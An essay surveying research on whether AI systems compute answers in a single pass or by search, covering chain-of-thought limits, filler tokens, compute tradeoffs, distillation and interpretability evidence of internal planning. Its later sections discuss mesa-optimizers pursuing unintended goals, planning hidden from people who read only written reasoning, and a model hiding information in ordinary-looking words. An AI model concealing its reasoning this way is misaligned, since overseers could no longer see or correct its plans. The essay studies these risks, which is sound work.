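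Li and colleagues' experiments with small transformers agree with the theory. The transformers solved the permutation task with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, about what a model would get by guessing one of five numbers. Li and colleagues also checked whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more information during training. They trained another group of models with the same intermediate results as targets, but didn't let them write the results out before answering. These models still failed on the permutations, although they did fairly well on a sum that a network can compute in parallel.

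The number of written steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of steps adds very little if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A chain that grows in proportion to the input lets a transformer track any process with a fixed number of states, such as the line of five people.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) expect a network of limited depth to struggle with a lot of planning in one pass. They base this on an older result about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choosing actions under uncertainty. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't solve the general planning problem for these processes.

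They also estimate how much serial computation current models can fit in. Their measure counts the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between one piece of readable text and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the longest possible chain is at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, so a longer prompt gives the model more to work on but almost no more steps in which to do it. The total is an upper bound on simple arithmetic, and a single step of reasoning probably uses up many of these operations.

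The limit is less severe in practice, because the proofs concern inputs of unlimited length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with $d$ layers can determine whether a path connects two points in a graph of up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ points. With 40 layers that is 1,024 points, and with 60 layers it is more than a million. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. There are also problems that nobody knows a general way to solve in parallel. One is repeated squaring, which Li and colleagues also tested, where each result is the input to the next calculation.

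Chess performance depends on depth as well, up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small network while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The network solved 55 percent of the puzzles with 2 layers, 41 percent with 4, 80 percent with 8, 81 percent with 16, and 80 percent with 32. More layers allow a longer internal calculation, but beyond 8 layers the networks either didn't learn to use the extra ones or lost as much from having narrower layers.

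### Filler tokens

Unlike written reasoning steps, meaningless text carries no intermediate results, but it can still help a model slightly. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 mathematics problems to answer without a chain of thought. When he inserted filler tokens, such as a row of numbers unrelated to the problem, its accuracy rose from 45 to 51 percent.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports similar gains for open-weight models. Filler raised a DeepSeek model from 61 to 70 percent on a task about the positions of letters, and 50 counting tokens raised a Kimi model from 27.3 to 35.6 percent on a task that required adding two facts. A large Qwen model improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on the addition task. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. This makes sense because each position in these models can draw only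 on what comes before it, so the model can't work on the question during filler that precedes it.

The extra tokens give the network more places to compute. Each dot passes through every layer and can hold a partial result for the final position to read. But these calculations run in parallel, and the path from the question to the answer still has the same number of layers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes this as wider computation, whereas a chain of thought allows deeper computation. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that even with plenty of filler, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve, so it would still be unable to do the permutation task for long lists.

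A network also has to learn to use filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained transformers to use dots to solve two difficult algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve by answering immediately. Training succeeded only when it included detailed guidance designed for the purpose. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a language model did no better with dots than without them. Newer models have thus become better at using parallel computation that was available all along.

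This may also be how the horizon for immediate answers has grown. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, finds that a related measure of serial depth has increased only slowly across open-weight models in recent years. If the same is true of closed models, most of the improvement must have come from more knowledge, better shortcuts and better use of width, and little of it from additional steps.

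Developers could also change the architecture. A recurrent network passes information from one token to the next inside its activations, and other designs return a hidden state to the first layer without turning it into text. Either change would allow much longer calculations before the model writes anything. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole block of text over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that the model's longest chain of operations between readable points is 1.1 times as long as the corresponding Gemma 4 model's if people can read the intermediate versions, and 28.6 times as long if they can't. A system like this could do more serial work without a written chain of thought, but it would still have to do the computation each time someone used it.

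## What search costs compared with training

A search has to run again for every new problem, and the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of turns it looks ahead. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in an average position. A program that tries every move and every reply for six turns, three for each side, has to consider $30^6$, or 729 million, lines of play. If a learned policy selects three moves in each position and the program ignores the rest, only $3^6$, or 729, lines remain.

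Selecting those moves takes comparatively little computation, because the policy runs only once in each position where the tree branches, for a total of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 runs. The advantage also grows with depth. With a million times more computing power, the program that tries every move could look about 4 turns further ahead, while the selective one could look more than 12 turns further.

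But the selective program can miss the best line. If the policy's three choices include the best move 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the program keeps the best line through all six turns only 74 percent of the time. AlphaZero reduces this risk by giving unpromising moves fewer visits instead of removing them.

Conventional engines can also skip most lines without a policy, using a technique called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds one good reply to a move, it can stop examining the other replies. At best, this reduces the 729 million lines to about 54,000. Pruning works that well only if the program tries the best moves first, and a learned function can also choose that order.

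### When training pays for itself

Training a network makes economic sense if people use it often enough. The break-even number of uses is

$$n^{\star} = \frac{C}{c_{\text{search}} - c_{\text{network}}},$$

where $C$ is the cost of training, including the cost of producing the training data, and the other two terms are the costs of one answer from each method.

Labelling the ChessBench data took as long as running about 510 million Stockfish searches at 1.5 seconds each. The network would have to replace slightly more searches than that to save the time spent on labelling, because it takes 57 milliseconds per position itself.

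The result is close to the roughly 530 million positions that Ruoss and colleagues labelled, because Stockfish had to search each position to label it. The network saves as much search as the labelling used only once it has answered about as many new positions as its training set contained, which would take about ten million games between two copies of the network. The same rule applies to any network that learns from one full search per example.

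The true break-even point is higher, because this calculation leaves out the compute used to train the network. It also treats the network and Stockfish as equally strong, although the network plays considerably worse. A fairer comparison would use a shorter search that plays only as well as the network. If that search took 0.15 seconds, each use of the network would save 0.093 seconds, and it would take more than 8 billion positions to recover the time spent on labelling. If the search took less than 57 milliseconds, the network would save no time. Ruoss and colleagues say that their models are too slow to be practical and would do badly in computer tournaments with limited computation. Stockfish is also unusually hard to beat on efficiency, because it uses its own small, fast network to evaluate positions.

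### Trading training for search in Hex

Developers can train a network a little more and search a little less, or the reverse. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the number of layers, their width and the length of training. He saved 2,800 versions during training and rated them from games against each other. All the models trained with a search tree of 64 nodes, but on the largest board Jones also tested selected versions with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed for a given playing strength by a factor of about 15, down to a tree of one node, the smallest possible search.

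This surprised Jones, who had thought inference took much less compute than training and hadn't expected one to substitute for the other so easily. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might face.

The exchange rate determines how a developer should divide a budget. Let $T$ be the training compute, $N$ the number of uses, and $c(T)$ the inference compute that each use needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose that $c(T) = kT^{-\alpha}$, where $k$ is a constant. In Hex, 10 times more training divides the inference compute by 15, so $\alpha = \log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$. The total cost is

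$$T + N k T^{-\alpha}.$$

At the lowest total, a small increase in $T$ adds as much to training as it saves in inference:

$$1 - \alpha N k T^{-\alpha-1} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \alpha N c(T).$$

A developer should therefore spend $\alpha$ times as much on training as on inference over the system's lifetime. For Hex, this means 54 percent of the total goes to training and 46 percent to inference. Jones didn't calculate this split. It follows from his exchange rate only if the rate stays the same at every scale, a unit of compute costs the same in training and in use, and the developer knows in advance how often people will use the system.

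Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* proves the same rule. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and that increasing training compute tenfold cuts inference compute tenfold. The developer can then get the same performance with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. Epoch AI checked the rule against a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Language models at the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took roughly three times as much compute as a generated one, so training a model took about as much compute as a year of inference.

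Even when a developer splits the compute budget equally between training and search, each use can involve very little search. With the Hex exchange rate, if a system gets 100 times more use, its developer should use 8.3 times more compute for training, and the compute per use falls by a factor of 12. The shares of the budget don't change, but each answer relies more on amortized computation. A system for a few specialists should therefore search more on each problem than one that serves hundreds of millions of people.

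### Where the exchange rate changes

A single value of $\alpha$ doesn't describe even Hex perfectly. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended Jones's experiments. For weak players, 10 times more training cut inference by a factor of about 40, which gives an $\alpha$ of 1.6. Near perfect play, about 40 times more training cut inference by a factor of only 13, which gives an $\alpha$ of 0.7. At perfect play, extra training saved no inference, because larger networks couldn't reach that level without more search.

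The Hex result favours planning for work at the limit of what a network can do. It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond Hex, because performance in Hex is capped at perfect play and most human work has no such cap.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared groups of leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70 percent, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is 14 times as many, close to Jones's factor of 15, although Ruiloba Portilla describes it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.

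However, a larger model uses more compute per token, so the saving in compute is smaller than the saving in tokens. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson say that a single run of a model takes about the square root of its training compute. A model with 10 times the training compute would then use about 3.2 times as much compute per token, and the saving would shrink from a factor of 14 to about 4.5. This makes $\alpha$ roughly 0.66. The groups also contained models from different dates and companies, so they differed in more than training compute.

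According to Epoch AI, training compute and inference compute can usually substitute for each other only over a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that, adding more of one saves less and less of the other.

### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

With reasoning models, developers can hold pretraining fixed and ask how much inference compute additional reinforcement learning can replace. Toby Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to answer this. In one, 100 times more inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The second line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so Ord estimates that going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

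He checked the estimate against later models, and two results fit it. During the training of o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 26 to 88 percent. o3 also received about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same result. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, but OpenAI hasn't said how much more reinforcement learning it received.

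If a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute replaces a 100-fold increase in inference compute, $\alpha$ is 0.5. Total compute is then lowest when reinforcement learning uses half as much as lifetime inference. Ord doesn't draw this conclusion, which requires the same assumptions as the Hex calculation and also requires pretraining compute to be fixed.

Suppose a developer spends 100 units on pretraining, 1 on reinforcement learning and 100 on inference. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the developer does best by raising reinforcement learning to 13.6 units, which lowers inference to 27 and the total from 201 to 141. Even a poor exchange rate can therefore justify much more training when the starting amount is small. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning did start small, adding about 1 percent to the cost of training o1, and that the tenfold increase for o3 may have raised the total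 training cost by only another 9 percent.

Reinforcement learning is cheap to scale up only while it is a small part of the total training cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies that total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to require longer reasoning, which users or developers must pay for each time they run the model.

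In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord had found a similar pattern when he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that he assumed was its starting point. On hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher, but only 6 of those points remained when he compared answers of equal length. Longer reasoning, with up to 30 times as many tokens, accounted for the other 28 points, or 82 percent of the gain. It accounted for 63 percent of the gain on GPQA-Diamond and 92 percent on a mock version of AIME. The comparison covers only one company's models, and if the starting point was a better model than Ord assumed, the contribution of reinforcement learning would be even smaller.

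Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, but this is his least secure figure. It assumes that 100 times more pretraining is worth 1,000 times more inference, for which he cites Jones among his sources. At Jones's rate, it would be worth only 225 times more inference, which would lower the estimate from a million to about 50,000. Even that increase would be far too large once reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pretraining.

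### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that Ord's estimate relies on little data. He took the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, though he later found a numbered version that confirmed the range he had assumed. The more serious objection is that the slope can change. In one comparison, a newer training method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with additional compute, although the experiments were much smaller than o1's training. If a better method doubled the slope in OpenAI's charts, 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning would improve performance as much as 100 times more for inference, and $\alpha$ would rise from 0.5 to 1.

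Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning lets models complete some tasks that no amount of inference made possible before. No exchange rate between training and search applies to those tasks, because search could not have replaced the training. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the newly possible tasks often need long chains of reasoning, and that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve performance on a task the model can already do.

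Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Its main example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for a similar score. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3. At that pace, it would fall by a factor of about 5 in a full year.

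Part of this fall came from amortization, because the newer model reached the same score with far less computation in its written reasoning. But a lower price per token makes a long search cheaper too, so it needn't change the balance between the two methods.

### How quickly prices fall

Other studies broadly agree that costs have fallen rapidly, but they disagree about how much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This counts the long outputs of reasoning models, which a price per token misses. Among the models with the best combinations of price and performance, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 and that the rest comes from cheaper hardware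 and stronger competition.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the yearly fall at 13-fold. Ruiloba Portilla calculated a median yearly fall of 73-fold for a group of benchmarks, but other ways of averaging the same data gave 27-fold or 32,000-fold, so his result is weak evidence of the exact rate.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, more cautiously found that the listed price of a token, adjusted for the model's capability, fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. His index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the estimates of a faster decline track the cheapest model that reaches a given score. He couldn't establish any decline in the price of a completed task. But his token counts came from a single period in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply them to earlier months, and they covered too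 few of the relevant models to test the 13-fold estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues' study gives a better estimate of the cost of a fixed task, because it used the tokens each model actually produced. But it covers benchmarks, on which distilled models do unusually well, so the cost of ordinary work may have fallen more slowly than the study suggests.

While fixed tasks became cheaper, the most capable systems became more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. In one early case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on the first version of ARC-AGI. About half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond coincided with higher spending on inference. Epoch AI's reply therefore answers the worry that a particular task will stay expensive, but it doesn't show that the hardest work will stop needing large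 amounts of computation at inference.

Falling prices also make it harder to recover the cost of training. Suppose people use a system at a steady rate, and the money that training saves on each use falls in proportion to the price of search. If search gets $g$ times cheaper each year, total future savings equal $1/\ln g$ years of savings at today's rate. This is about seven and a half months when $g$ is 5, and about five months when $g$ is 10. In either case, a project that needs a year of savings at today's rate to break even will never do so. Developers who expect prices to fall quickly should train mainly for tasks that people will perform very often and soon.

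### Which tasks favour each method

Amortized computation suits common tasks because the compute used in training is spread over many uses. Networks also tend to learn these tasks best. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that AlphaZero's networks evaluated frequent positions more accurately than rare ones. In Connect Four, the frequent positions come early in the game and are the hardest to search, because so many continuations follow from them. The network was therefore most accurate where search would have needed the most compute, and less accurate in rare, late positions, which a search can solve quickly.

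The frequencies followed Zipf's law, which also describes words in ordinary text. Under this law, the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If a million different work tasks followed this pattern exactly, training on the thousand most common would cover 52 percent of all requests. The rest would be spread over 999,000 tasks, many of them too rare to justify training for each one.

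A network can also learn frequent positions at the expense of important ones. In Oware and Checkers, some late positions appear very often but matter little to the result. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks got better at these positions but worse at more important early ones, and their playing strength fell.

Urgent tasks also favour amortization, because planning can be too slow. V-JEPA 2's planner needed 16 seconds for each movement, which is too long for catching a falling glass, however much planning saves on training.

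Search makes more sense when a problem is rare and the answer is valuable. A search that costs $10 and raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points is worth running if success is worth more than $500, even if nobody faces the same problem again. A mathematical proof or a new chip design could justify the expense. Some search results can also be reused without a neural network. AlphaEvolve searched for a scheduling rule once, and Google's data centres can apply it continuously.

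When a program can check answers with little computation, as in writing code and proving formal statements, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a model can match one trained with about 1,000 times as much computation by using up to a million times more inference. By their rule of thumb, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations needs about $10^{12}$ operations per token, or $10^{15}$ for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A smaller model trained with $10^{21}$ operations could match it by spending $10^{21}$ on each problem. For a single problem, the smaller model would use 500 times less computation in total, counting training. After about 1,000 problems, the larger model would use less. These figures combine a rough rule with the most favourable estimate of how much training inference can replace, so they illustrate the effect of repeated use but don't predict a real break-even point.

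An AGI would do some tasks by amortized computation and others by planning, and which it mainly relied on would depend on whether we count tasks or compute. Suppose 99 percent of its tasks need one unit of computation each, and the other 1 percent need 1,000 units each because they involve a long search. Amortized computation would handle almost all the tasks, but the searches would use 91 percent of the inference compute.

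Neither method handles unfamiliar emergencies well, because there is no time to search and the network has had little relevant training. A developer can prepare for some of them by searching for good responses in advance and training a network on the results.

### How distillation moves work into the weights

Distillation turns the results of heavy computation into training data. A developer runs a search or a reasoning model on many problems, keeps the good answers, and trains a network to reproduce them. The network can then answer similar problems with less computation. For example, ChessBench uses a tree search as the teacher, and DeepSeek trained a smaller model on solutions from its reasoning model, R1.

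The break-even formula also applies to distillation. Suppose a reasoning model costs 30 cents per question and produces a million solutions for $300,000. If a student model trained on those solutions costs 3 cents per question, each use saves 27 cents, and the developer recovers the $300,000 after about 1.1 million uses. The cost of training the student raises this number. Distillation can be worthwhile much sooner if the developer already has the solutions, perhaps because customers paid for them.

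A student model can use less compute than its teacher by doing less work per token or by writing fewer tokens. A small model that copies a large model's full chain of thought saves compute only in the first way, because it still has to write out every step. When the student also learns to skip steps, some of the reasoning moves into its weights. Epoch AI gives the example of Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but Epoch AI doesn't say whether distillation was responsible. A student can't absorb every long calculation this way, because the amount of serial computation in a single pass is limited.

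Developers can repeat the process by letting the improved model reason for longer, collecting its best answers and training the next version on them, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its own searches. Ruiloba Portilla finds conditions that would make this easier, including lower inference costs, but no direct evidence of how far companies have taken it with language models. He does find that developers do more training to make models cheaper to use. Models have shrunk by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of the training budget alone, and developers have trained them on more data to compensate.

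An average benchmark score can hide the weaknesses of small distilled models. Epoch AI says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that below some size a model is probably too small for strong general work however it is trained. Ruiloba Portilla cites a possible reason from Huang and colleagues, who found that small models can fail to learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up their limited capacity. A developer could distil most everyday requests into a small model and still need a larger model, or a longer search, for the unusual ones.

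## Whether trained networks carry out search themselves

Distillation trains a network on the results of a search. Training might also produce a network that has learned to search, even if its developers never intended this. Such a network could answer in a single pass and look fully amortized while it compared possible courses of action in its activations. People who looked only at an AGI's written reasoning and the programs around it would then underestimate how much it plans. Internal search would also weaken Millidge's case that amortized systems are safer, because a system with a planner inside could choose actions far from anything in its training data.

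### Mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a trained network that runs its own optimization process a mesa-optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented in the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching. Good results therefore can't show that a network searches, since that depends on the algorithm it runs.

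Programmers choose the training objective, but they don't choose the objective that a mesa-optimizer uses. Suppose an agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would plan an efficient route to the furniture.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce internal search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the range of remaining options. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. The network can do $x$ bits of search whenever it is used, but building that ability takes $f(x)$ bits of training. The rest of the training improves the network's ready-made responses and has to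 cover all $N$ situations. The best amount of internal search is therefore

$$x^{\star} = \arg\max_x\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits and each bit of internal search takes 50 bits to build, so the network can have at most 20 bits of search. A network that relies entirely on search gets those 20 bits for each kind of situation, however many kinds there are. A network without search has to divide its 1,000 bits among them, so it gets 100 bits for each of 10 kinds but only 10 bits for each of 100. Search therefore provides more bits for each kind when there are more than 50 kinds.

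A general system would face far more than 50 kinds of situation, but the model assumes they have nothing in common. Real tasks overlap a great deal, so one improvement to a learned function can help with many of them. The more they overlap, the more varied the environment must be before internal search becomes worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues say their model makes many questionable simplifications.

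Training may favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. For example, a short program that can solve any maze takes less space than a list of every turn in a long one. But a limit on running time favours precomputed answers over search. Training also improves a network in small steps, which could make search hard to learn because a partial search algorithm may be no better than none.

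Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that a chess network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well. Several networks now play strong chess while choosing each move in a single pass, so researchers can check whether they contain such a search.

### Why Millidge expects little search in a single pass

In a postscript to his Conjecture post, Millidge says he thinks it would be difficult for a powerful mesa-optimizer to form within one forward pass. He argues that a direct optimizer needs a lot of iteration, while current networks have a fixed number of layers, no recurrence, and no way to split a calculation into branches as a tree search does. He is "fairly uncertain" about this and says that larger networks or better architectures could change his assessment.

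The limits on serial computation support him, but only against deep search. A network could examine several moves in parallel and look one or two turns past each in few consecutive steps. The number of layers limits how far ahead it can look, but is little evidence of whether it looks ahead at all.

One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the range of possible networks without recurrence is very large. Another pointed out that language models imitate goal-directed people well, and inferred that something close to search must happen inside them. A third answered that a model trained on so much text could have learned rules of thumb that look goal-directed. The bottle cap example supports that answer, since behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

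Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues take nearly the opposite position from Millidge in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, hypothesizing that transformers perform well because their architecture is biased towards mesa-optimization within a single pass. As a possible early example of mesa-optimization, Millidge himself mentions that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems, perhaps by an internal method that improves an estimate step by step. This would be optimization, but fitting a line to data doesn't involve predicting an action's consequences, so a network could be a mesa-optimizer in the broad sense without planning.

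Millidge also distinguishes search within one pass from search across several passes linked by the text a model writes. He thought a mesa-optimizer might form across passes by hiding extra information in ordinary-looking words. Such hiding is less necessary in reasoning models, because their developers give them space to write out intermediate steps.

### What counts as evidence

To show that a network works towards a future step, researchers must show that its activations contain information about that step and that changing this information changes what the network does. They often look for the information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the later step from the activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why a successful probe isn't enough. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even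 though the model doesn't need a plan to count.

Their definition has two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and its activations already represent Austin. If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model meets the condition for forward planning. It does not meet the condition for backward planning, because it would still write "is" first, which fits whatever the capital is called.

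Even backward planning falls short of explicit planning, because the model may have represented only one possible outcome. To compare outcomes, a network must represent at least two, evaluate them, and choose based on that evaluation. General-purpose search requires more, since the same procedure would have to work on new problems and with new goals.

### What researchers found in game-playing networks

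The best-known evidence is Jenner and colleagues' finding that, in some positions, Leela's policy network represents future moves and its output depends on that representation. This doesn't show that the network compares different lines of play, as a tree search would.

A 2025 study by Sandmann and colleagues comes closer to showing a comparison. According to Miłosz and colleagues, the study tested a smaller network from the same family on puzzles with a single winning move. The middle layers often arrived at the winning move, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. When Sandmann's team adjusted the activations to counteract this preference for safety, the network went back to the winning move in most of these cases.

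The network therefore had at least two candidate moves, and a later stage of the calculation chose between them. But it could have chosen by weighing two learned preferences, one for attacks and one for solid positions, without working out where either move leads. A tree search would have kept the winning move once it found the win.

Miłosz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the outputs of their larger network, which ranked the winning move second in 71 percent of the puzzles it failed. They conjecture that their self-play training partly corrects the same override.

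Researchers have also looked for representations of future moves in networks that play Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Hubinger and colleagues would expect search to form more easily in a recurrent network, which can store intermediate results and keep working on them. But finding a representation of a later push wouldn't show that the network had considered any alternatives. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) criticize existing studies of planning, including those on chess and Sokoban, for looking a fixed distance ahead, needing probes made for one task, or covering only a narrow domain (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*).

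### Planning a word in advance

Language models produce one token at a time, but the right word sometimes depends on a word that comes later. Hanna and Ameisen used this dependence to test five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is going to write "accountant", it has to write "an" first.

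All the models were usually right when the correct article was "a", which is more common. The two smallest always chose "a", even when "an" was correct, while the largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. To see how the models chose, Hanna and Ameisen broke the activations down into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They found that features for the planned word, such as "accountant", were already active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", probably because the models write it by default.

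The "accountant" feature could have raised the score of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the feature while keeping all the other features fixed, and its effect on "an" became much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passed through intermediate features that represent the need for a particular article, which is backward planning over a distance of only one word.

Rhyming poems require more preparation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". As Nainani and colleagues recount, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line. The model normally ended that line with "like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, and the words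 before the rhyme changed too.

Claude therefore represented two possible endings and prepared for one of them. This is stronger evidence of search than most of what has been found in language models, but the experiment doesn't show that Claude worked out a line for each ending and judged which was better. It could have written towards whichever word was more strongly active.

Other models complete the same couplet without a plan. Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and Nainani and colleagues found no feature that both represented the final word early and influenced the words before it. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, when cues from the sound and meaning of the first line combined to select it.

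Larger Qwen-3 models also plan less than Claude. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 percent of the time. It showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line, and near the end its activations picked up the required sound from the first line. Changing the features for that sound made the larger models use a different rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

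To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from each altered line and had the model complete it with the new rhyme. The model did no better than when it started from the original line. The change had altered some earlier words, but not in a way that prepared for the new ending. A few features in the larger models did seem to plan short phrases such as "in the night".

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

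*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a study of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, shows especially clearly that a model can have information without using it. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break before the second line, and this signal grew stronger with model size in all three families. The probe results alone would suggest that the largest models all planned the rhyme there.

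Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63 percent of the completions to the other rhyme (95 percent interval: 48 to 78 percent), though the exact figure is uncertain because the test used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect. These models still relied on the last word of the first line, and changing the activations there did change the rhyme.

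Gemma also relied on that word in its early layers. Around layer 30, five attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) copied the rhyme to the line break. When Ma and Rui altered only what passed along this route, they got 90 percent of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break. This mechanism carries a constraint forward, but it doesn't compare possible lines of verse.

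Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B and lacks this mechanism, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grows with scale in a single model family, and architecture or training data may matter as much as size.

The same model can also plan in one place and improvise in another. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. One task was to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, and the model used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. A feature for the "2" was active before the model began writing the formula. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model abandoned the formula, tried to compute each number from the previous one, and failed the tests. The feature may have represented the formula more generally, but in either case the model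 had chosen its approach before writing it out. It showed no such preparation on similar tasks, or even for neighbouring tokens.

Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and rhymes, which is evidence against a general-purpose search procedure in the models they studied. They attribute the separation to training, in which a model learns to plan where planning improves its predictions most. They also suggest why pretraining produces so little planning. During pretraining, a model predicts each word from text that a person wrote, so the words before a rhyme already lead up to it, even if the model would have chosen worse ones. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan because it trains a model on its own output, where poor preparation leads to failure.

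That matters because developers of current reasoning models use reinforcement learning heavily, while most of these experiments used small open-weight models. The one larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed the clearest planning. Frontier models may therefore plan further ahead inside their activations than these studies found.

### Reasoning in hidden states

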